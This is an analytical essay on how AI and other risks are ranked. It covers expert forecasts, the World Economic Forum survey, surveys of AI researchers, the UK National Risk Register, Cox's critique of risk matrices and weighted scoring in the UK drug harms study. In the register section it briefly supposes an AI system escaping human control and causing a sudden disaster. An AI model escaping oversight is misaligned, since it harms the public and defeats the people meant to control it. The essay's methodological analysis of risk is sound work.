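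These figures are close to the MIT panel's, and the superforecasters are no longer the more sceptical group. One set of superforecasters gave 0.01% and another gave 18%, but the first was asked about 800 million deaths and the second about 50 deaths or a large financial cost. Some forecasters may also have become more worried between 2022 and 2026. For the deaths of at least 10% of humanity, the LEAP experts' estimate of 0.3% by 2030 is well within the range that Saeri and colleagues cite.

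Some of the gap probably remains. The LEAP question covered every way AI could cause such an event, and 50 deaths were enough to qualify. The MIT figure of 21.5% is for only one of 24 risks, and its threshold for deaths is far higher. But the MIT question covered harm that builds up over five years, while the LEAP question covered a single event.

The difference also comes partly from how the answers were pooled, since the MIT figures are means and the tournament's are medians. The MIT experts' answers were skewed toward high values, so their median is probably well below 21.5%. Switching the tournament's figures from medians to means could matter far more, because one superforecaster gave extinction a 21.9% chance, and a single answer that high can raise a mean substantially.

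The question format may also have raised the MIT estimates. In a separate survey of the public for the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about one in 15 million when the question used odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. A Forecasting Research Institute staff member, commenting on the institute's announcement, expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but nobody had tested either group. The MIT experts had 100 points to distribute, which encourages whole-number answers. The smallest such answer above zero is 1%, which is 100 times the superforecasters' estimate for a catastrophe by 2030.

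These doubts affect the MIT study's probabilities more than its ranking of the risks. If every figure were ten times too high, none of the 24 risks would reach a 10% chance of catastrophe, but the ranking would change only if some risks were exaggerated more than others. The tournament cannot show whether they were, because it treated AI as a single risk. Saeri and colleagues could have checked both the probabilities and the ranking by also asking each panel for the chance that its risk would kill 10% of humanity by 2030.

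## The World Economic Forum survey: ranking risks by average impression

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, publishes a yearly ranking of global risks. The ranking is based on its Global Risks Perception Survey, which it has run for two decades. Like the tournament, the survey treats AI as a single risk, but it asks people for a rough score instead of a probability.

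### How the survey works

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) uses a survey of 1,302 people from August and September 2025. Of the respondents, 38% worked in business, 24% in academia, 13% in civil society, and 10% each in government and international organisations. About 56% lived in Europe or North America. The Forum recruits from its own network and describes the respondents as leaders and experts. It counted a response if the person answered at least one question beyond personal details and spent at least two minutes on the survey.

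The list has 33 risks, including war, inflation, extreme weather and infectious disease. AI has one entry of its own, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies". The Forum defines a global risk as the possibility of an event or condition that would harm a significant share of the world's GDP, population or natural resources.

Survey respondents "estimate the likely impact (severity)" of each risk over two years and over ten years. They use a scale from 1 ("low severity") to 7 ("high severity"), with no labels on the points in between. The Forum then ranks the risks on each horizon by their simple average score. In a separate question, respondents pick the one risk they think is most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026.

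### Where AI stands

| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30 | 5 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| Lack of economic opportunity or unemployment | 13 | 14 |
| Talent or labour shortages | 29 | 32 |
| Online harms | 12 | 18 |
| Decline in health and well-being | 31 | 28 |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 28 | 20 |
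| Geoeconomic confrontation, such as sanctions and tariffs | 1 | 19 |

AI rises further between the two horizons than any other risk. The entries for jobs, health and misinformation cover harm from every cause, so the survey cannot rank job losses due to AI against psychological damage due to AI. A respondent who expects AI to flood the internet with lies can count that harm under misinformation, AI or both.

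### Changes from year to year

AI ranked sixth on the ten-year list in the Forum's 2024 and 2025 reports, and now ranks fifth. It could have risen without anyone becoming more worried about AI, because natural resource shortages fell from fourth to sixth. That drop alone would have moved misinformation from fifth to fourth and AI from sixth to fifth, even if their own scores had not changed.

The list of risks also changes between surveys. In 2022, adverse technological advances were one broad entry, ranked eighth over a ten-year horizon, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026). The 2026 list separates AI, in 5th place, from other frontier technologies, in 25th, so the eighth and fifth places belong to different categories.

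A risk's rank can depend a lot on how the Forum divides the list into entries. Environmental risks, for example, fill five of the top ten places in the ten-year ranking, including the first three. If the Forum merged all five into one entry and that entry still scored above AI, AI would be third.

Readers can easily mistake a difference between time horizons for a change over time. The Nightly's *Tariffs and AI’s downside pose top global risks for business* reports that AI moved from 30th place "as of last year" to fifth in the latest rankings, but both ranks come from the same survey, which the same people answered within the same six weeks.

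Ranks also exaggerate small differences. All 33 ten-year averages lie between 3.5 and 6, so neighbouring risks are less than 0.08 points apart on average. If individual scores typically differ from the average by 1.5 points (an assumed but plausible figure), an average of 1,105 scores has a margin of error of about 0.09 points. A move of one place is therefore weak evidence of a real change in concern. The scores would be a better guide to whether concern about AI has grown, because they don't depend on how other risks are scored.

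### What a respondent is rating

The words "likely impact" can mean at least three things: how bad the harm would be if it happened, how bad the most probable outcome is, or how bad the harm is after allowing for its probability. Suppose three respondents all believe that AI has a 2% chance of causing a disaster within ten years and will otherwise do little harm. On the seven-point scale, one rates the disaster and answers 7, another rates the most probable outcome and answers 1, and the third makes some allowance for the low probability and answers 4. Their average is 4, the same as if all three had been certain of moderate harm.

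The results suggest that many respondents take probability into account. In the two-year ranking, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons or hazards are 28th, far below online harms in 12th place. Hardly anyone would think online harms worse than a nuclear war if both happened. But nobody knows how much each respondent lowered a risk's score for being unlikely.

The World Economic Forum tells respondents to consider effects on populations, the economy and environmental resources, but not how to weigh them. A business leader and an ecologist could therefore agree on every fact about a risk and still give it different scores. The scale also has no anchored levels like those in the MIT study, so respondents must decide for themselves what a 5 means. The survey avoids implausible monetary values for a life, but only because respondents don't report how they weigh deaths against money and environmental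 damage.

The Forum shows everyone the same list, so a respondent who scores everything too high does not change the order. The survey therefore largely avoids the MIT study's panel effects. It does not avoid them entirely, because the 1,105 people who gave severity scores include anyone who rated at least one risk on one time horizon, and those who stopped partway may have differed from those who finished.

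A bigger problem is that people use different amounts of the scale. In an invented example, one respondent gives risk A a 7 and risk B a 1, while two others give A a 4 and B a 5. Two of the three think B is worse, but A ranks higher, with an average of 5.0 to B's 3.7. The person who uses the whole scale has more influence than the two cautious respondents combined. That may be reasonable if the wide gap reflects a strong, well-founded opinion, but the gap may reflect only a habit of giving extreme answers.

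### Two years or ten

Both rankings cover the same risks and use the same scale and respondents, so comparing them is a good test of how much the time horizon affects the order. Six risks appear in the top ten of both. The rank correlation between the full rankings is roughly 0.5, where 1 would mean identical orders and about 0 unrelated ones.

Most of the disagreement between the two-year and ten-year lists comes from a few risks. AI, biodiversity loss and critical change to Earth systems each rise by more than 20 places on the ten-year list, while geoeconomic confrontation falls by 18. Of the 33 risks, 14 move by three places or fewer. Misinformation ranks above unemployment on both lists, but the order of AI and unemployment depends on the time horizon, with unemployment 17 places above AI over two years and nine places below it over ten.

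It is less clear why AI's rank changes so much. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents see AI's harms as relatively distant, or as part of more current risks such as misinformation and armed conflict. If they see the harms as distant, AI's low two-year rank is a real judgment about the near future, but if they counted its present harms under other headings, the rank is mostly an artefact of how the list divides risks.

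The time horizon cannot fully explain AI's rank, which was 8th for 2026, 30th for the next two years and 5th for the next ten. The 2026 rank came from asking respondents to pick the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis that year, and only about 50 people, or 4%, picked AI. In a vote for a single risk, a risk can rank high because a few people consider it the worst of all, while an average also counts everyone who is unconcerned. The MIT study's top-three question has the same effect, but to a lesser degree.

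Diffuse harms can rank low when respondents vote for a single top risk. Online harms ranked 12th by average severity over two years but second to last in the vote, with less than 1%. Many respondents apparently thought these harms were fairly serious, but almost none thought they were the most likely source of a global crisis. Psychological damage from chatbots would probably also rank low in any survey that asks only for the greatest danger.

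A separate Forum survey also suggests that AI's harms do not seem distant to everyone. Between March and June 2025, more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies each chose the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. AI came first in Germany, second in Ghana and third in Indonesia. Some of these leaders may have been thinking of lost business as well as harm to the public.

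Respondents may also disagree about what a horizon means. The average score for geoeconomic confrontation was lower over ten years than over two, even though a ten-year period includes its first two years and so should contain at least as much total harm. At least some respondents must have been rating something other than total harm, perhaps how bad things would be at the end of the period. If so, a risk that does great damage in 2027 and then fades could score low on the ten-year list.

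Scoring risks over a longer horizon also requires more assumptions about the world. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future*, 46% of respondents expected only a few actors to be able to develop frontier AI in 2035, while 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to. Few took a position in between. Someone's ten-year score for AI could depend on which future they imagine, and an average over both groups would describe a future that hardly anyone expects.

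Which of the Forum's two horizons to use depends on the purpose. A company planning next year's security budget needs the short-term ranking, while a funder whose research will take eight years to produce results needs the long-term one. A report that quotes AI's rank should therefore also give the horizon.

### Asking AI researchers what worries them

Surveys of AI researchers can separate harms that the Forum puts under one heading. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents rated whether 11 scenarios, such as the spread of false information and worsening inequality, deserved no concern, a little, substantial or extreme concern. More than half chose substantial or extreme concern for six of them.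 The survey is now mainly of historical interest, since the respondents had seen only the first year of widely used chatbots.

"Concern" has the same ambiguity as the Forum's "likely impact", because a scenario may deserve concern for being probable, terrible or neglected. The ranking also depends on which answers the analyst counts. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of researchers report substantial concern and 5% extreme concern about false information, while 40% report substantial concern and 30% extreme concern about engineered viruses. False information ranks higher if the analyst adds the two levels (85% to 70%), but engineered viruses rank higher if only extreme concern counts (30% to 5%).

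The same survey asked about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and half of the respondents put the probability at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take part, but declined because many of the questions seemed to assume an existential-risk perspective. If others declined for the same reason, the remaining respondents may have been more worried than the field as a whole. Framing is a separate problem, since asking about extinction can make it seem more plausible even to a representative sample.

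An open question avoids suggesting any particular danger. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" The team concluded that existential threats were not the field's main worry. This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, because someone can think that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and still name misinformation, which is already happening, as their greatest worry. Although direct questions may inflate tail risks, open questions may undercount them because people tend to answer with whatever comes to mind first.

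*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Favouring a slowdown is a stronger statement than giving a high score for concern, because it supports a policy that requires sacrifices. But it does not rank the harms, since a researcher who wants a slowdown to protect jobs would give the same answer as one who wants to prevent extinction.

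### The case for such surveys

Surveys like these take little time to complete. Respondents answer the Forum's severity question with 66 quick scores, one for each of 33 risks on two time horizons. The MIT study required far more scores per risk. A short survey can therefore reach ministers and executives who would not complete three rounds of a Delphi study.

Such surveys are also easy to repeat, so they can reveal shifts in opinion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median date by which AI researchers expected human-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Both dates may be wrong, but the 14-year shift suggests that opinion in the field had changed. The questions and the kinds of people who answer have to stay much the same for such comparisons to be valid. Unlike LEAP, the Forum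 does not follow a fixed panel, so some of the movement in its rankings may come from a change in respondents.

The best defence of these surveys is that they record what influential people worry about, which is worth knowing even if the worries are mistaken. Responsible AI UK makes this argument for its survey of researchers, valuing their answers as evidence of how they see the risks, not as predictions. The World Economic Forum also says that its report does not offer predictions. If business leaders see AI as a problem for the 2030s, they are unlikely to pay for precautions now, and anyone hoping to persuade them needs to know that.

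This defence does not justify using the ranking to divide a safety budget, since a record of worry does not estimate how much harm each risk will do. The Forum could make its survey more useful for that purpose by asking about likelihood and impact separately, as it did until 2021. Respondents would have to give twice as many scores, but readers could then tell whether people ranked a risk low because they thought it was mild or because they thought it was unlikely.

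## The UK National Risk Register: scoring likelihood against impact

The UK government asks separately how likely a risk is and how bad it would be, then plots the two answers on a grid. The World Economic Forum no longer separates these questions. The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment that departments and local emergency planners use. The latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July and contains 95 risks, from heatwaves to nuclear miscalculation.

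### From a risk to a point on the grid

The department responsible for a risk first writes a reasonable worst-case scenario for it. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill from an unknown pathogen. The House of Lords committee report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) describes the choice of scenario as a subjective judgement about where to settle between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one.

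Both scores apply only to this scenario. If officials chose a milder pandemic instead, the likelihood score would rise and the impact score would fall, so the point would move on the grid even though the danger from pandemics had not changed.

The department then estimates the chance that the scenario will occur at least once in the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, or in the next two years for malicious risks such as terrorism, which can change faster. Likelihood and impact each get a score from 1 to 5. The example bands for deaths and cost below come from the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025).

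| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1 to 8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 9 to 40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 41 to 200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 201 to 1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The different periods can give malicious risks slightly lower likelihood scores than equally likely accidents. Suppose an attack and an accident are equally likely in any given year, and each has a 4% chance of happening within two years. Over five years, the chance is about 9.7%. The attack scores 3 for likelihood because it is assessed over two years, while the accident scores 4 because it is assessed over five.

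The seven dimensions of impact are human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the environment and international order. Officials score each from 0 to 5 and combine the scores into one. At the time of the Lords report, they took an average. Sir John Beddington, a former government chief scientific adviser, told the committee that this was not meaningful. The 2026 guide describes overall impact as "driven by the most severe consequences" but gives no formula.

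The rule for combining scores across dimensions can change which risk ranks higher. In a hypothetical case, one risk scores 5 for human welfare and 0 on the other six dimensions, while another scores 2 on all seven. Averaging ranks the second risk higher, with 2 against about 0.7. Using each risk's highest score ranks the first higher, with 5 against 2.

Reassessment can move a risk a long way on the matrix. The impact score for loss of drinking water rose from 1 in the 2025 register to 5 in the 2026 edition, after further analysis found much larger effects on essential services, and the risk is now in the same cell as the pandemic.

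Like the MIT rubric, the bands imply a price for a life. Dividing the lowest cost in each band by the lowest number of deaths gives £1 million per death at level 1 and about £10 million at level 5. After level 2, the price roughly doubles with each level because costs rise tenfold and deaths only fivefold. The price still reflects a judgement about how to weigh deaths against money, but it varies much less than in the MIT rubric.

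Outside experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies then challenge the department's work, looking for uncertainty and inconsistent scores. Nobody averages their opinions, so no pooling rule can distort the result, but readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. Because different departments score different risks, a cautious department could place its own risks higher on the grid. This is the same problem as the panel effects in the MIT study, although central officials and the shared expert review should reduce it.

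### Where AI appears

The grid covers acute risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The 2025 grid therefore had no entry for AI, and the 2026 guide still classes AI as chronic. The guide mainly discusses how AI worsens acute risks, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. Departments must explain how AI and other chronic risks affect the acute risks they assess.

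An AI system that escaped human control could cause a sudden disaster, which would fit the definition of an acute risk. Asked in a February 2026 parliamentary question whether the next register would include such scenarios, Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, pointed to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which includes them. They are therefore not compared with pandemics or floods on the national register's grid of likelihood and impact.

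The national register's purpose partly explains why AI is hard to find in it. An earlier method paper, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), tells officials to avoid several scenarios with very similar consequences. A blackout caused by an AI system calls for the same generators and rescue teams as any other blackout, so emergency planners need only one entry. But anyone trying to prevent blackouts needs to separate the causes, because making AI systems safer is different work from maintaining power lines. AI safety research is mostly prevention. Sir Mark Walport, another former chief scientific adviser, told the House of Lords committee that officials used the assessment fairly effectively for handling emergencies but only variably for decisions about prevention.

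### Slow harms in a separate analysis

The register last included chronic risks in 2020. Before the split, officials had to fit them into the same format as floods and explosions. The method paper's instructions were to describe the worst case for a problem such as modern slavery as an increase over a specified period. *Building resilience*, the Royal Academy of Engineering's review of the 2019 assessment, found that such scenarios were difficult to define and their impact was difficult to measure. Some users had likened assessing the different risks to "comparing apples and oranges". The academy recommended a separate but linked process for chronic risks.

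The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks. The government gathered evidence on each risk, used workshops and existing scenarios to explore possible futures, and mapped how the risks might affect one another. It gave no probabilities or impact scores, arguing that such methods work less well for systemic, lasting problems. The analysis therefore doesn't rank the chronic risks against one another or against acute risks.

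Job displacement is prominent in the chapter on AI, which identifies repetitive roles in finance and insurance as especially exposed and warns that tax revenue could fall. The chapter leaves the extent of job losses open and does not mention psychological damage to users.

Both harms could reach the top of the impact scale if they happened suddenly. If a million workers each lost £30,000 in pay, the cost would be £30 billion, which is level 5. The 2025 register counts mental health effects among casualties, and more than 2,000 casualties is also level 5. An incident that left 2,001 people with depression could therefore score 5 on that measure, while chatbots that gradually caused depression in many more people would get no score.

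The split is based on the kind of response a harm needs, which is sensible for emergency services, but it doesn't show which harm is larger. A minister deciding between flood defences and retraining for displaced workers would find a score for the flood and a discussion of possible futures for the jobs. The minister could easily take the missing score as a sign of low priority, even though the government never compared the two harms.

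Slow harms can be scored, though awkwardly. Experts could estimate the chance that AI will put at least a million people out of work for a year by 2031, and officials could assess the effects on the same seven dimensions. The MIT study scored slow harms in a similar way, though it left experts to separate job losses due to AI from those that would have happened anyway.

### The disasters that a "reasonable" scenario leaves out

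The word "reasonable" keeps planners from devoting all their resources to the most extreme event imaginable, but a single scenario can miss most of the danger. In the 2017 register, the scenario for emerging infectious diseases, including new coronaviruses, involved several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths. In a House of Lords (2023) debate, the committee's chair compared that figure with some 211,000 deaths from COVID-19. The register also had a separate scenario for pandemic influenza, with 20,000 to 750,000 deaths, so the government had considered a disaster of that size but expected a different virus.

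Scoring only the reasonable worst case can leave out the tail risks that account for most of the expected harm. Suppose AI-assisted attacks on hospitals have a 10% chance of killing 50 people and a 0.1% chance of killing a million. The register would probably score the first outcome as the reasonable worst case and leave out the second as too extreme. But the first contributes 5 expected deaths and the second 1,000, so the scored scenario covers only about 0.5% of the expected deaths.

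The older method paper also set a minimum likelihood for non-malicious risks, generally a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the superforecasters' median probability for an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 was 0.01%, or about 1.2 in 100,000 a year. The risk would only just qualify on that estimate, and a slightly lower estimate would have excluded it.

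### What Tony Cox found about risk matrices

A grid like the UK's is called a risk matrix. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox mathematically compared the rankings these grids produce with rankings by probability times severity.

He found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously order fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The UK grid has 25 cells for 95 risks, and one cell in the middle holds 11 of them. One risk in that cell could have a 1% chance of 41 deaths and another a 5% chance of 200, so their expected deaths could differ by a factor of 24.

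A related problem, which Cox calls range compression, is that very different quantities get the same score. It is worst in bands with no upper limit. An accident that kills 1,001 people and an influenza pandemic that kills 750,000 both score 5 for deaths on the UK scale.

A matrix can also put the smaller risk in the higher cell. Here are two invented risks, scored with the UK bands for deaths alone:

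| | Chance over five years | Deaths if it happens | Likelihood score | Impact score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 24% | 200 | 4 | 3 | 48 |
| Risk B | 6% | 210 | 4 | 4 | 12.6 |

B is directly above A on the grid, although A's expected death toll is nearly four times as high. Ten extra deaths put B in a higher impact band, while A's much higher likelihood makes no difference because 6% and 24% are in the same likelihood band. This kind of error cannot happen when one risk scores higher on both axes, because that risk must be both more likely and deadlier.

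When one risk is more likely and another more severe, the grid doesn't rank them until someone colours the cells. Cox proved that if every risk in a red cell must have a larger expected loss than every risk in a green cell, no red cell can share an edge with a green one. Otherwise, a risk just inside the green cell at the high end of the shared edge would have a larger expected loss than a risk just inside the red cell at the low end. A consistent matrix therefore needs at least one colour between red and green.

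Cox shows that a risk matrix can do worse than chance when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that likelier risks tend to be milder. Suppose a grid has four cells, with both axes running from 0 to 1 and divided at 0.5, and every risk's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75. A risk with a likelihood of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35 goes in the lowest cell, and its expected loss is 0.14. A risk with a likelihood of 0.70 and a severity of 0.05 goes in a higher cell, but its expected loss is only 0.035. Every risk in the lowest cell has a larger expected loss than any risk in a higher cell, so someone who used the grid to choose between one of each would be wrong every time, whereas tossing a coin would be right half the time.

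AI harms roughly fit this pattern, since some psychological damage and job loss are far more likely than mass death. A matrix with 25 cells will produce fewer errors than one with four, but risks with this pattern are hard to rank correctly with any matrix.

### Logarithmic bands

The UK grid avoids part of Cox's criticism because its scales are logarithmic. Each step in likelihood or deaths represents roughly a fivefold increase. Adding a risk's two scores is therefore close to adding logarithms, which corresponds to multiplying probability by deaths. (This does not justify averaging severity levels in equal steps across several outcomes, as the MIT study did.)

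For risks outside the open-ended bands and the lowest band for deaths, which spans a factor of eight instead of about five, a two-point gap between the sums always gives the right order by expected deaths. A one-point gap between such risks can give the wrong order, but only when their expected deaths differ by a factor of less than about five. In the example above, A totals 7 and B totals 8, and the error is a factor of 3.8. An error of that size may not matter much, given how uncertain most estimates are.

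The argument does not hold for tail risks because they are in the open-ended bands. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 0.01% chance of killing a tenth of the UK's roughly 69 million people. It scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, so its total of 6 ranks it below A and B. Yet its expected death toll is about 690, more than 14 times A's.

### A screen or a ranking

Another defence of the grid is that it is meant only to sort risks into broad groups. The earlier method paper used red, amber, yellow and green for these groups. Red risks were likely to need their own plans, while planners could deal with many others through general preparations for consequences such as mass casualties or lost electricity. If two neighbouring risks both get a suitable plan, their exact order does not matter. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, warned the Lords committee against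 judging how much attention a risk deserves solely from its position on the matrix.

However, a screening tool must catch large dangers reliably, and the grid's scenarios and open-ended bands make it weakest at that task. The government also presents the grid as more than a screening tool. Its guide says the consistent method lets users "compare different threats accurately and prioritise their actions", and the government selects the country's most significant risks by likelihood and impact.

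### What changed after the reviews

The House of Lords committee found that the assessment neglected long-term and connected risks and was biased against unlikely disasters. It also criticised using a two-year horizon for every risk. The Royal Academy of Engineering recommended several scenarios for each risk where appropriate, and wanted priorities to depend more on impact and preparedness than on likelihood. The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* (2023) reports that the academy's findings contributed to changes in the 2023 assessment and register.

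The current method reflects much of this advice. Officials assess non-malicious risks over a five-year horizon, analyse chronic risks separately, and update the assessment more often than every two years. For some risks, they use several scenarios when the impacts or the planning would differ substantially between them. The UK Government includes a national power outage among the most significant risks despite its low likelihood.

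Extra scenarios cannot fix the top of the impact scale, because a pandemic with 5,000 deaths and one with 500,000 would still both score 5 for deaths. The government could cover the whole UK population by replacing the top band with seven new ones, each reaching five times as many deaths as the last. The hundredfold difference in deaths would matter a great deal to someone deciding how much to spend on preventing each pandemic, though planners might reasonably answer that either one would overwhelm hospitals and that the response would start in the same way.

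## The UK drug harms study: weighting different kinds of harm

The National Risk Register combines seven kinds of impact into one score, but the government does not publish the formula. Researchers who rank drugs have a similar problem, since one drug kills by overdose and another breaks up families, but they have published their formula and its weights. In 2010 David Nutt, a psychiatrist whom the British government had dismissed as its chief drugs adviser the year before, ranked 20 drugs in *The Lancet* with Leslie King and Lawrence Phillips. They used multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), in which a group scores each item on several criteria, decides how much each criterion counts, and adds up the results:

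overall score = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + wₙ × sₙ

Each s is the item's score on one criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. The weights add up to 1.

### Scoring 20 drugs

The panel consisted of two invited specialists and members of the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, which Nutt had founded after his dismissal. They met for one day and used 16 criteria. Nine covered harm to users, such as death by overdose, dependence and lost relationships. The other seven covered harm to other people, such as injury, crime, family problems and economic cost.

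On each criterion, the panel scored the most harmful drug 100 and a harmless one 0, so a drug half as harmful as the worst scored 50. Cohen (2010), in *The concept of ‘drug harms’*, doubted that such scores form a ratio scale and that experts with limited knowledge of each drug could set them at all. A weighted sum needs only an interval scale, but the panel still had to judge that going from 20 to 40 added as much harm as going from 60 to 80.

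| Drug | Points from harm to users | Points from harm to others | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 |
| Tobacco | 17 | 9 | 26 |

Alcohol ranked as the most harmful drug overall because of the harm it does to people other than the drinker. Crack and heroin both ranked above it on harm to users alone.

### How swing weighting works

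A score of 100 only marks the worst drug on a criterion, so a 100 for crime and a 100 for environmental damage need not be equally bad. To make the scores comparable, the panel gave each criterion a swing weight, set by judging how much the move from its worst to its best level matters.

1. The panel takes a group of related criteria, such as physical harms to users. For each one, it considers the swing between no harm and the harm done by the worst drug on the list.
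2. It picks the swing that matters most and gives it 100.
3. It compares the other swings with that one. A swing that matters half as much gets 50.
4. It takes the top criterion from each group and compares those in the same way, which links the groups.
5. It divides every weight by the total, so that they add up to 1.

Each comparison requires judging how large the difference in harm is and how much a difference of that size matters. A weight therefore has no meaning without the range it covers. In the UK study, economic cost had a weight of 12.8%, while the two criteria for users' deaths had 11.5% between them. The range for economic cost ran from nothing to the total for the drug that cost the country most, whereas the ranges for deaths described the danger to an average user, so the weights do not show that the panel cared more about money than about lives.

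For the same reason, a panel cannot produce a usable weight by answering whether deaths matter more than distress. If the deadliest risk on a list would kill one person and the most distressing would make ten million people depressed, distress should get nearly all the weight, even if everyone on the panel thinks a death is far worse than a case of depression.

### Deaths against distress

An invented example with two AI risks and two criteria shows how much can depend on the weights:

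| | Score for deaths | Score for distress |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe risk | 100 | 0 |
| Diffuse psychological risk | 20 | 100 |

If w is the weight on deaths, the weight on distress is 1 − w, and the overall scores are:

catastrophe = 100w

psychological = 20w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 80w

The two risks score equally when 180w = 100, which puts w, the weight on deaths, at about 0.56. At a weight of 0.5, the psychological risk ranks first by 60 to 50, while at 0.6 the catastrophe ranks first by 60 to 52. Two panels could agree on every score and still disagree about the order because of a small difference in the weight they give to deaths.

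It is hard to judge whether w should be 0.5 or 0.6 without attaching quantities to the harms. Suppose the catastrophe has a 1% chance of killing a million people, which is 10,000 expected deaths, and the psychological risk leads to 2,000 suicides and gives ten million people mild depression for a year. The catastrophe causes 8,000 more expected deaths, so the two risks are equally bad if one death is as bad as 1,250 cases of depression (ten million divided by 8,000). A weight of 0.6 on deaths implies 1,500 cases per death. People can at least argue about that figure, and the Global Burden of Disease project makes similar conversions using years of healthy life.

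Now suppose the organisers add a third risk, with 20,000 expected deaths and no distress. It becomes the new 100 on the scale for deaths, so the catastrophe's score on that scale falls to 50 and the psychological risk's to 10. If the panel leaves the weight on deaths at 0.6, the catastrophe scores 30 overall and the psychological risk 46, so their order reverses even though nobody has changed their mind about either risk. This happens because the same weight now covers a range twice as large, so a death counts for as much as 750 cases of depression instead of 1,500.

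The correct response is to double the weight on deaths relative to distress, so the weights change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.75 and 0.25. The scores become 37.5 and 32.5, which puts the catastrophe back ahead by the same proportion as before. Anyone who borrows weights from an earlier study without checking that the ranges match can make this mistake.

### Rank reversal

Decision analysts call it a rank reversal when adding or removing an item changes the order of two others. A weighted sum with swing weights avoids this if the panel resets the weights whenever the ranges change, or if it fixes each scale in advance, for example by defining 100 as 100,000 expected deaths regardless of what is on the list. The drug studies define 100 by the worst drug on the list, so they depend on resetting the weights. This also means that their scores can't be compared across lists. Van Amsterdam, Phillips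 and colleagues (2015), in *Ranking the harm of non-medically used prescription opioids in the UK*, applied the method only to heroin and prescription opioids, so a score of 50 in that study does not represent the same amount of harm as 50 on a list that includes cannabis.

Other methods are more exposed. In the analytic hierarchy process, people compare items in pairs, and the method turns their answers into shares that add up to 100% on each criterion. In 1983 Valerie Belton and Tony Gear showed that adding a copy of an item already on the list could change which item came first. Here is an invented version with equal weights on deaths and distress:

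| | Points for deaths | Points for distress | Overall share, three risks | Overall share, four risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 6 | 2 | 40% | 27.1% |
| Psychological damage | 1 | 6 | 35% | 28.1% |
| Cyberattack | 3 | 2 | 25% | 17.7% |
| Second epidemic | 6 | 2 | not listed | 27.1% |

With three risks, the epidemic has 60% of the points for deaths and 20% of those for distress, an average of 40%. Adding a second epidemic takes away a large part of the points for deaths but few of those for distress, so the first epidemic loses more than psychological damage does and falls behind it. In a list of AI risks, dividing one catastrophe into two entries could therefore push both below a diffuse harm.

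Rank reversals can also occur in TOPSIS, which ranks items by their distance from the best and worst values on the list, and in ELECTRE and PROMETHEE, which rank items by how strongly each one beats each of the others. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them prevents this kind of reversal, because the ratio between two items' products stays the same whatever else is on the list. But a product is zero if any score is zero, so the catastrophe in the earlier example would come last because it scores zero for distress.

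A second possible epidemic does not make the first one less bad than depression. Some researchers argue that a reversal can be reasonable, since a buyer can learn something about the old options from a new one, but it is hard to see how that would apply here.

### Total harm and harm per user

The best-known criticism of the UK study is *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness* (Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson, 2011). Caulkins and his colleagues objected that the overall score added together harm to users, which the panel had scored per person, and harm to others, which it had scored mainly for the whole country. They illustrated the difference with meteorites, which are very harmful to anyone they hit but hardly affect a country's death rate.

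Their main example compared tobacco, which scored 26, with the sedative GHB, which scored 19. Britain had about 8.5 million smokers and 50,000 GHB users. The panel had judged the two drugs about equally bad for each user, so the total harm to smokers should have been around 170 times the total harm to GHB users. But the formula treated these totals as equal, and tobacco's wider use affected only its score for harm to others.

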